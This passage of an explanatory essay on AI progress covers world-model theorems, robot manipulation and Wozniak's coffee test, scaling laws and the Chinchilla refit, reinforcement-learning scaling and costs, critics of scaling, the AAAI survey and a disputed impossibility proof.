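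### Whether a capable agent must have a world model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that a robot does not need an internal model because the world is its own best model. It can look again instead of predicting. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that this cannot be the whole story for an agent that reliably reaches many different goals. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

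- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in.
- The rules never change, and every state is reachable from every other.
- For every goal with up to n stages, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

Anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then work out the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

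√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose a worn button on a coffee machine works 80% of the time, and δ is 0.1. The error is at most 19 percentage points if the agent can handle goals with 11 stages, and at most 6 points if it can handle goals with 101.

The proof extracts these probabilities by offering the agent a choice between two goals, such as "press the button 100 times and have it work at most k times" and "press it 100 times and have it work more than k times". If the button works about 80% of the time, a good agent picks the second goal when k is 60 and the first when k is 95. It switches at about 80, so the button's success rate can be inferred from its choices. An agent that always chose well between such goals must therefore contain this information in some form, even if nobody designed it to have a world model.

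The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Such an agent does not need a world model, because it can know which button is best without knowing how often any of them works. The proof also does not show that an agent uses its model to plan. The agent's choices contain the information, but the agent might have no way to consult it.

Most of the theorem's assumptions fail in a kitchen, where the coffee is hidden behind a cupboard door and a broken mug can't be made whole again. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to worlds that the agent sees only in part and to agents that act partly at random. It also shows that less general agents must contain some of the same information. Richens and colleagues tested their method on a small artificial world with 20 states, and it recovered a fairly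 accurate model even though the agents failed completely at some goals. The theorem therefore makes it unlikely that engineers can avoid learning how the world works. It doesn't settle whether they should build a separate world model, as LeCun does, or let a large network learn one by itself.

### Why hands are harder than theorems

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement. He attributed this paradox to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills are highly refined and feel effortless, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and we notice how hard it is.

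The pattern has held up well in one respect, since machines have now proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for over a century, but still struggle to handle boxes. But a skill's evolutionary age doesn't reliably predict how hard it is for machines. Recognising faces is also an ancient skill, and computers have become very good at it. Arvind Narayanan thinks the paradox mostly reflects which problems AI researchers chose to work on.

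The supply of data is probably a better explanation. People have written down a great deal of mathematics, but not how hard to squeeze a mug. Even V-JEPA 2 was trained on about 16,000 hours of ordinary video for every hour of robot data. Videos of people don't replace robot data, because they show where the fingers go but not how hard they press.

Holding a mug shows what touch adds. When two fingers hold an object of weight W, each must press with a force of at least W/(2μ), where μ measures how well the surface grips. A full mug weighing 0.6 kg needs about 6 newtons per finger if it is dry and μ is 0.5. If it is wet and μ drops to 0.2, it needs about 15 newtons, which could crush a paper cup. A camera can't measure μ, but people feel the mug begin to slip and tighten their grip in roughly a tenth of a second, using thousands of touch sensors in each hand. The arm in the V-JEPA 2 trials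 had a two-fingered gripper and a single low-resolution camera, and took 16 seconds to choose its next move.

Small errors are also more likely to cause failure when a robot has to touch objects. A robot can still reach a door if its planned route is off by a centimetre, but a gripper that is off by the same amount may miss the rim of a cup or knock it over. This is one reason a video generator's physical mistakes matter more for a robot than for a person exploring a scene.

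### Making coffee in a strange house

Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed a test that combines these abilities: a robot has to enter a house it has never seen and make a cup of coffee. It must find the kitchen, recognise the coffee machine and work out its controls, much as a player does in ARC-AGI-3. It also has to search the cupboards for coffee and a mug, remember which ones it has already opened, fill the tank without overfilling it, and notice if no coffee comes out.

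Robots have managed parts of this. In January 2024 the company Figure showed a humanoid robot putting a pod into a coffee machine and starting it, after training on demonstrations of that task. In April 2025 another company, Physical Intelligence, reported that robots running its model π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, though they often made mistakes. The second result is closer to Wozniak's test, but both companies were describing their own products. The 2026 evidence from unfamiliar buildings is mostly about navigation.

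There seems to be no public record of a robot passing the full test, and a simple calculation shows why that isn't surprising. Suppose a robot finds the kitchen 51% of the time, the success rate of the better direction-following system in real scenes, and then has to handle eight objects, each with the 80% success rate that V-JEPA 2 had with cups. If it gets one try at each object, it will make coffee in about 9% of houses (0.51 × 0.8⁸). If it can notice a failed grasp and try once more, its success rate per object rises to 96%, and it will make coffee in about 37% of houses. Noticing and correcting mistakes would therefore help it more than a modest improvement in its grip, as long as the mistakes didn't break anything it needed.

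Wozniak's test also leaves many of its conditions unspecified. A robot that succeeds in a house with a pod machine may fail in one where the owner uses a stovetop pot. A convincing pass would require many houses, a time limit, and someone other than the manufacturer to choose the houses.

### Whether AGI needs a body

Definitions of AGI differ on whether physical skill counts. Hendrycks and colleagues leave it out, which is reasonable in that a person who becomes paralysed does not become less intelligent. Burnell and colleagues include motor control among the ways a system can produce output. The AI Impacts definition also requires a machine to do physical jobs such as wiring a house, so the machine needs some kind of body.

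Researchers in embodied cognition make a stronger claim, that understanding depends on acting. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes the psychologist James Gibson's idea that we see in order to move and move in order to see. The classic evidence is an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. They raised pairs of kittens in darkness except for sessions in a carousel, where one kitten walked and pulled the other in a basket. Both saw much the same things, but only the kittens that had walked learned to use their sight normally, for example by putting out a paw when they approached a surface.

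The robot results give this view some support. V-JEPA 2 learned a lot from video, but it could not control an arm until it was trained on data that linked movements to their effects. Sixty-two hours of such data were enough, and they came from arms that people had operated. Dreamer 4 also learned from other players' actions. Both systems needed data on the effects of actions, but they did not have to perform the actions themselves first.

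Language models are harder for the embodied view to explain. GPT-6 Astra has never touched anything, yet it works out the rules of unfamiliar games and writes programs to win them. A defender of the view can reply that the model inherited what the people who wrote its training text had learned by acting with their bodies, and that playing games is itself a kind of action. This is plausible, but it implies that a machine can get much of its understanding second-hand. A body then looks less like a requirement for thinking than a requirement for particular kinds of knowledge and work, such as knowing how a wet mug feels when it starts to slip.

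## How scaling works

Training data for robots is scarce, but developers of language models have had the whole written internet. For several years they improved their models mostly by scaling, which means using more computing power, data and weights with broadly the same method. Scaling has been unusually easy to plan because a network's average prediction error falls along a smooth curve as these inputs grow. Engineers can estimate the curve from small, cheap models before they pay for a large one.

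### A formula for prediction error

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights. They measured each network's loss, the average −log p penalty on text it had not seen. With enough data, doubling the number of weights multiplied the loss by about 0.95 across the whole range of sizes. Making a network deeper or wider without adding weights hardly changed the loss.

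They concluded that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.5 times as large but give it only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice and built very large models, such as DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and learned from 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this wasted much of the computing power. They trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to the results:

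L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be sure how a sentence that begins "My favourite colour is" will end. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

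The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives:

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

With ten times as many weights and ten times as many tokens, it gives:

L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 = 1.81

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the larger model needs a hundred times as much computation. A loss of 1.94 means the model gives the right token a probability of about 14% (as a geometric average), and a loss of 1.81 means about 16%. A perfect predictor would average about 18%.

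Toby Ord told 80,000 Hours that halving the remaining error takes a million times as much computing power. This matches Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05, since 2^(1/0.05) is about a million, but that calculation counts the whole loss as error. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, most of the loss is the unavoidable term E, and a hundredfold increase in computing power halves the rest, from 0.25 to 0.12. The returns are still poor, but much better than Ord's figure suggests.

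Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much computation as Gopher. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, even though it was a quarter of the size. From then on, developers increased data about as fast as weights, using 20 tokens per weight as a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio gives the lowest loss only for a fixed amount of training computation. A company that expects heavy use will often train a smaller model on far more text, because it is cheaper to run.

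The constants themselves were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph and fitted the formula again:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

This gives 1.97 and 1.89 for the same two models. The original formula predicted 1.81 for the larger one, slightly below 1.8172, the limit that no model could reach under the new fit. The software that searched for the original constants had stopped too early, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the fit worse. The original fit implied about 70 tokens per weight, while the new one implies about 20, in line with how Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla. The conclusion that weights and data should grow together still holds. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirmed it by measuring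 the graph more precisely. The fitting method is still widely used, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026).

### Why the curve doesn't predict abilities

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it may barely change when a particular skill improves a lot. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a larger model raises its probability of getting these tokens right from 10% to 90%. The model has more or less learned arithmetic, but its loss falls by only about 0.0002. *AI scaling myths* objects more generally that scaling laws describe how well a model predicts the next word, whereas users care about which new abilities appear, and no law covers those.

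In 2022 a group led by Jason Wei, then at Google, collected examples of what they called "emergent" abilities, which seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. Small models scored close to zero on tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, but scores rose sharply beyond a certain model size. If dangerous abilities also appeared this way, tests on smaller models would give no warning.

Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, each equally likely to be right, and the test gives no credit unless all ten are:

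| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model's accuracy per token rises steadily from 50% to 99%, but the share of answers it gets entirely right stays nearly flat and then rises steeply. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic, the improvement was much less sudden.

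This makes emergence less mysterious, but it can still be dangerous. A program with one wrong line may not run, and an attack on a computer system can fail at any step, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. Developers could watch the smoother score for early warning, but only for tasks they had thought to test. They would also need to know how many steps the task takes and whether the model can recover from a mistake.

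### Scaling reinforcement learning

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that developers mainly scaled pre-training from 2020 to 2023 and that reinforcement learning (RL) became a new focus in 2024. RL teaches a model much less per unit of computation than pre-training does. In RL, a model may write 10,000 tokens of working and learn only whether its answer was right, whereas pre-training corrects it at every token.

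Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on measuring the returns, mostly on mathematics problems. They found an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R is the share of attempts that succeed after an amount of computation C, and R₀ is the share before RL. A is the ceiling, B sets how steep the curve is, and C_mid is the computation that achieves half the possible gain. (A and B have nothing to do with the constants in the loss formula.)

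Suppose a model starts at 21%, its ceiling is 61%, B is 1 and C_mid is 2,000 GPU-hours. It reaches 41% after 2,000 GPU-hours and 57% after 20,000. Raising the total to 200,000 adds only another 3 or 4 points.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted how the run would continue up to 100,000. The ceiling depended on the training recipe. Doing one part of the calculation with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, while many other popular adjustments only changed how fast the model approached it. A larger model also had a higher ceiling. The curve describes one model practising repeatedly on one set of problems, so it doesn't imply a limit on RL in general.

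It also isn't clear how far ahead such curves can predict. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that forecasts in mathematics were very reliable up to twice the computation used to fit the curves, but forecasts in coding and planning were less reliable. It also reports that most developers never train long enough to reach the plateau. Such forecasts are useful to an engineer halfway through a run, but they are little help in predicting the effect of a hundredfold increase in computation.

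### The price of longer reasoning

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the returns from reinforcement learning (RL) with those from inference compute, using two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. A hundred times as much inference compute raised o1's score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. A hundred times as much RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, the improvement from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL. OpenAI's graph for o3, the next model, shows a similar slope.

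Scaling up RL was cheap at first because developers used so little of it. If RL costs 1% as much as pre-training, ten times as much RL raises the total training cost by only about 9%. A chart from xAI in July 2025 suggested that the two cost the same for its model Grok 4. At that ratio, ten times as much RL multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimates that RL would need a millionfold increase to match the improvement between one GPT generation and the next. For Grok 4, that would mean replacing each of its 200,000 chips with five data centres as large as the original, and using five years of the world's electricity. In November 2025 he expected another jump or two from RL before cheap scaling ended.

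Developers would then depend on longer reasoning, which adds to the cost of each use of the model. The cost of human labor rises in proportion to the length of the task, so an eight-hour job costs about eight times as much as a one-hour job. But Ord notes that in METR's data on GPT-5 and earlier agents, extra spending adds less and less to the length of the tasks agents can do, until it adds nothing.

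Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the gains from RL come largely through longer outputs, but disputes that the cost will last. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given ability generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the tenfold rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI concedes that the real fall may be slower, because the cheap models that copy expensive ones do especially well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere.

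It also doubts the 10,000-fold figure, which Ord estimated from a few points on graphs with most of the axis numbers missing. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best recipe improved more than twice as steeply as a common older one. If the same were true of OpenAI's models, 100 times as much RL would bring the same improvement as 10,000 times as much. But those experiments were much smaller than OpenAI's, so neither number is dependable. Ord's argument about costs is stronger, because RL stops being cheap once it is a large part of the training bill, however steep the improvement is.

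### What the growth has delivered

Epoch AI notes that individual benchmarks are poor records of long-term progress, because models usually reach the top scores within one to three years. Its Capabilities Index addresses this by linking nearly 40 benchmarks. If an old model and a middling one both have scores on an easy benchmark, and the middling model and a new one both have scores on a hard benchmark, the index can place all three on one scale.

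The best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of a similar change in three of the four measures it examined, including METR's time horizons. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason before answering. RL and inference compute therefore probably caused much of the acceleration. The comparison may exaggerate their effect, since developers put most of their effort into reasoning models and might have improved the others faster if they had worked on them more.

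The exact rates depend on how Epoch AI builds the index. *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in ability as going from 115 to 130. Individual scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a range of 151.5 to 158.4, which covers nearly half a year of progress. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* adds that looking for a single turning point may miss a more gradual acceleration.

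Size accounts for only part of these gains. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, Ord also assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. If the computation used for training also grows fourfold a year, the combined gain is twelvefold a year, and algorithms account for about 44% of the doublings. This split is rough because companies rarely publish how much computation they use, and estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely.

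Ord objects that these refinements do not change the shape of the curve. If halving the avoidable loss took 100 times the computation last year, it still does this year, though the starting point now takes less computation. His objection is fair for pre-training but less so for progress as a whole. Khatri and colleagues found changes that raised the maximum performance RL could reach, and the switch to reasoning models was a new method that made inference compute far more useful.

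AI may also be speeding up the search for better algorithms. According to the website Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR reportedly warned that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal, so this figure is weak evidence about the industry.

### Data, power, chips and money

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a rough idea of what it would take to keep scaling pre-training. The table below uses their published constants and multiplies both weights and tokens by ten at each step. It assumes that a training run lasts 100 days, and that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

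| Weights | Tokens | Predicted loss | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 170 | 0.24 megawatts |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 17,000 | 24 megawatts |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.75 | 1.7 million | 2.4 gigawatts |
| 70 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 1.72 | 170 million | 240 gigawatts |

The third model would need about as much power as two large nuclear reactors produce. The fourth would need about half as much electricity as the United States uses on average, to lower the loss by 0.03. Better chips and algorithms would reduce these requirements. If algorithms improved threefold a year, they alone would offset a hundredfold step in a little over four years.

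They would not supply the text. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that all public human writing amounts to about 300 trillion tokens, after allowing for quality and some repetition. That would be enough for the third model but not the fourth. Developers can also train on video or on text written by models, but Hoffmann and colleagues' formula doesn't show how much either would help. RL needs less human text but a steady supply of problems whose answers can be checked.

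Funding has so far kept up with the cost of scaling. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Higher revenue pays for more chips, which lead to better models and more revenue. But Ord argues in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that gains that depend on exponentially growing inputs cannot continue indefinitely. An industry with $50 billion in revenue that grew 4.7-fold every year would be about as large as the present world economy in five years.

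## Whether scaling is enough

Even if companies can keep paying for more chips, power and data, these may not be enough to produce human-level machine intelligence. People who argue about this often talk past each other, because "scaling is enough" can mean three different things:

- A network that predicts text well enough will have every ability a person has, so developers only need to make pre-training bigger.
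- Developers also need reinforcement learning, long reasoning, tools and saved notes, but more of all these will be enough. The leading systems of 2026 use this recipe.
- Some neural network trained on enough data will reach human level, but it may need a design or a way of learning that nobody has found yet.

The same evidence can count against one of these claims and in favour of another. Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models gained 14 points a year on its index while other models gained 6. This suggests that pre-training alone is not enough, but that the current recipe is working. Similarly, someone who says that language models will never become AGI may still expect another kind of neural network to.

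### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for relying on computation is Richard Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). It reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that use more and more computation beat methods that build in human knowledge, "and by a large margin". Researchers tended to work as if their computing power would stay fixed, in which case adding an expert's knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But computing kept getting cheaper, and simpler methods that could use more of it overtook those built on human knowledge.

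His first example is chess, where the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. Twenty years later, successful Go programs also relied on search, and they learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Computer vision programs once looked for edges and simple solid shapes, but neural networks that learned what to look for did much better.

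In his essay, Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that can use unlimited computation, but he didn't claim that bigger language models will become AGI. He wanted agents that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a model trained on the written record of human discoveries doesn't fit that description well.

Machines have overcome several more barriers since 2019. They have solved puzzles designed to resist memorisation, nearly all the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, and some open problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. This record is much stronger evidence for the current approach than for pre-training alone, because language models stayed poor at ARC-AGI-1 as they grew, until developers trained them to reason in writing. It is weaker evidence about learning on the job or handling objects, where progress has been slower.

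Greg Brockman and Dario Amodei both expect current methods to be enough, or nearly enough. In an interview that R&D World covered earlier in 2026, Brockman said that new models had gone from handling about 20% of a person's tasks to about 80%. He also said OpenAI still invests in pre-training because a more capable starting model makes fewer mistakes when it practises by trial and error, so it learns faster. Amodei likewise treats reinforcement learning as something to scale alongside pre-training. Both run companies that need investors to believe them, though they also see results before outsiders do.

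Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, takes a middle position. At an Axios conference in December 2025, he said developers should push scaling as far as it will go, because it will be at least a key part of AGI and might be all of it. He suspected, though, that one or two further breakthroughs would also be needed. That suspicion is hard to prove wrong, because people can disagree about whether an advance like the reasoning models of 2024 was a breakthrough or just more scaling.

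### Critics who want a different way of learning

LeCun, Sutskever and Sutton all think neural networks can go much further, but doubt that today's language models are the right kind. LeCun said in early 2025 that "We are not going to get to human-level AI by just scaling up ..." (Fortune, 2025). He thinks a model of text has no grounded way to predict what its actions will do in the world.

His more specific predictions have not been very accurate. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that pushing a table also moves an object on it. GPT-4 could answer such questions a year later. The fact was evidently implicit in what people write, even if they rarely state it.

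LeCun also argued that long answers were bound to go wrong. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover, the chance that an answer of n tokens is still right is:

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

Reasoning models now write far more than 10,000 tokens on hard problems and often finish with a correct answer. If e, the chance of error per token, is one in a thousand, the formula gives an answer of 1,000 tokens a 37% chance of being right and one of 10,000 tokens a chance of about 1 in 22,000. The formula fails because the models can notice a mistake and go back to correct it.

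His criticism is stronger for physical work. Language models have not learned to control a robotic hand from text, and robots still need data that link movements to their effects. But the systems he prefers have not surpassed language models at general tasks.

Sutskever's doubts deserve some weight because he helped start the era of scaling with AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. Transformer quotes him as saying that 2020 to 2025 was the age of scaling and that now it is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He thinks companies liked scaling because it was a safe way to spend money, and that making everything a hundred times bigger would improve models but not transform them. His main complaint is that models generalise much worse than people. He guessed that a machine that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

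In December 2024 Sutskever predicted that pre-training as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on. Pre-training continued in 2026, when Brockman said that OpenAI's latest run, codenamed Spud, contained about two years of research. Progress on Epoch AI's index had not slowed by September 2026. But Sutskever was right that developers would have to look beyond human text, and nobody has shown that machines can learn as much as people do from as little experience.

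Sutton has also become a critic of language models. He wrote to Gary Marcus and praised him as "the first to bite the bullet" about their limits. R&D World describes this as a public reversal, but it is consistent with his essay, which asked for machines that make their own discoveries. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton objected that a language model learns what a person would say but does not learn from what happens after it acts.

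His alternative is learning from experience. In the 1980s he and Andrew Barto described temporal difference learning, in which a learner corrects an earlier prediction as soon as it makes a better-informed one. For example, someone who expects to be home in half an hour but runs into traffic after five minutes can revise the estimate immediately rather than on arrival. The brain's dopamine system turned out to use the same method, according to Transformer.

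Reinforcement learning has since produced much of the progress, as Sutton would have expected. But it has worked best on models already trained on human text, which he thought would hold a system back. His criticism still applies after release, when a model's weights normally stay fixed.

### Critics who want more than a neural network

Marcus goes further and argues that neural networks need to be combined with other methods. He thinks they are unreliable at abstraction, meaning that they learn patterns from examples but often fail to apply the underlying rule to cases unlike those examples. He first wrote about this in 1998. He also thinks that a mind works in several ways, sequence prediction being one of them, and that an AI system should likewise combine different parts. His favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, a specialised program that predicts the structure of proteins.

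In 2022 Marcus argued that scaling was an empirical trend that could run out, like Moore's law, and that it would not solve these core problems. He later predicted that GPT-5 would disappoint people, and R&D World notes that many users reacted badly when it came out in 2025. Despite this reception, GPT-5 scored higher than its predecessors on Epoch AI's index, and later models continued to improve at about the same rate.

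Marcus also made predictions that are easier to check. In 2022 he listed five things he expected AI would still be unable to do in 2029. One was to translate proofs from ordinary mathematical language into a form that software can verify. AI systems did this for some very long proofs in 2026, but he had asked for arbitrary proofs from the literature, so he could say the task isn't finished. Another was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, and there is no sign of a robot that can.

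Part of Marcus's argument about combining methods has fared rather well. When GPT-6 Astra writes a search program to solve a maze, or checks a proof in Lean, software that follows explicit rules does the exact work. Marcus can count this as the kind of hybrid system he recommended. A defender of the current approach can reply that nobody had to build the reasoning rules into the network, since it learned when to use such tools.

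Chollet objected that language models adapt badly to anything new. In June 2024 he told Patel that OpenAI had set progress towards AGI back by five to ten years by drawing attention and money to language models. Six months later OpenAI's o3 did well on his test, and he accepted that it could adapt to tasks it had not seen before. He was right that scaling up pre-training would not solve his puzzles, but he seems to have underestimated how soon the same models would solve them with reinforcement learning and more inference compute. His point about efficiency remains unsettled, because ARC-AGI-3 does not account for prior training. He has since founded a laboratory, Ndea, that combines neural networks with a search through programs.

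| Speaker | Is bigger pre-training enough? | Is the current recipe enough? | Is some kind of deep learning enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Does not claim so | Yes, or nearly | Yes |
| Brockman | Does not claim so | Yes, or nearly | Yes |
| Hassabis | Probably not | Possibly | Yes |
| Sutskever | No | Probably not | Yes |
| LeCun | No | No | Yes |
| Sutton | No | No | Probably, if it learns from experience |
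| Chollet | No | Doubtful | Probably not by itself |
| Marcus | No | No | Not by itself |

The disagreement is about whether the current recipe is enough. None of the eight holds that pre-training alone is enough, although critics often attack that view. As Transformer observes, there is little hard evidence that the current recipe will stop working soon. But steady progress on benchmarks doesn't show that it can supply abilities that few benchmarks measure.

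### What the AAAI survey asked

In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. People often cite this result as evidence that most experts reject scaling. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported it as a result about scaling up large language models, which is narrower than the question. Respondents may not all have read "current AI approaches" the same way, since it could cover everything in use at the time, including reinforcement learning and robotics, or mean mainly pre-training.

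The sample was small and mostly academic. According to the AAAI (2025) report on the future of AI research, 475 people took part, of whom 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate laboratory. About a fifth were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people. If 31% answered the AGI questions, for example, it would be a share of about 147 people.

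A random sample of 147 would still show a clear majority, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. A more serious problem is that people chose whether to take part, and those with strong views may have been keener to answer. AAAI warns of this for the answers on embodied AI.

Another result suggests what many of the sceptics thought was missing. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit facts and rules, would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. That view is closer to Marcus's than to LeCun's or Sutskever's. AAAI published the survey in March 2025, before GPT-5 and long before machines began to prove famous theorems, and some respondents may have changed their minds since, especially about reasoning. The survey is good evidence that scepticism was common among academics at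 the time, but weak evidence about what the current recipe can do.

### A claimed proof of impossibility

Some critics say that human-level AI cannot in practice be learned from data. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They conclude that any such system built in the near future will be at best a decoy.

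A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of its size. For a problem of size n = 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, too many for any computer to finish in practice. If learning to think like a person were intractable, bigger data centres would help little.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who can draw as many examples as she likes from a source D. Each example pairs a situation, s, with something a person might do in it. She has to find a program A, no longer than a given limit, that satisfies:

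Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of human-like ones in situation s, and n is the size of the situation's description. The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. The margin ε(n) can be very small, as long as it does not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If 10 of 1,000 possible replies are human-like, a random guess succeeds 1% of the time, and the program only has to do slightly better. The engineer also needs only a small chance of finding such a program. If even this easy version were intractable, building a fully human-like machine would seem hopeless.

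The proof uses a problem that computer scientists already believe to be intractable, called Perfect-vs-Chance. It works like this:

1. Start with a source of questions and yes-or-no answers. Either some short program answers every question correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which.
2. Give examples from this source to the engineer's learning method, as if they were situations and human behaviour.
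3. Test the program it produces on new questions.
4. If the program does better than a coin, there must be a short program that is always right. If it doesn't, there is none.

A fast learning method would therefore give a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance. Since that problem is intractable, no such method can exist.

Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the mistake is in the second step. The engineer needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof assumes one that works on any data a computer can generate efficiently. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on the artificial questions in Perfect-vs-Chance. Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the scenes they respond to contain objects made of parts. The questions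 in the proof, by contrast, could come from a cryptographic function designed to have no pattern that anyone can learn.

Guerzhoy shows that the argument, if it worked, would also rule out learning tasks that machines can already do. The mathematics is not specific to people, so one can replace "human behaviour" with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection of pictures. The proof would then show that learning to label these photographs is intractable, but neural networks learned to do it in 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint, which is trivial.

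The proof does establish that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. But this leaves open whether human behaviour can be learned, since many problems that are intractable in general have easy particular cases.

One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, so their behaviour includes patterns as hard as those in Perfect-vs-Chance. Guerzhoy doubts this because people have little working memory and do long calculations on paper. If the data include the written steps, the pattern may be much easier to learn. Nobody can learn to predict the result of encrypting a message with a secret random key if the data leave out the key, but a machine doesn't need that ability to be as intelligent as a person. A repaired proof would also need an exact mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, and it would have to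 allow for networks whose design suits the data, as the design of the networks that learned ImageNet suited photographs.

Guerzhoy's reply defeats the proof but, as he acknowledges, does not show that human-level AI is achievable. Pointing to today's language models does not directly refute the original claim either, because that claim is about how the difficulty grows with the size of the situation. A machine might also reach human level without learning to imitate people closely, just as a Go program can beat every person while playing moves no person would choose.

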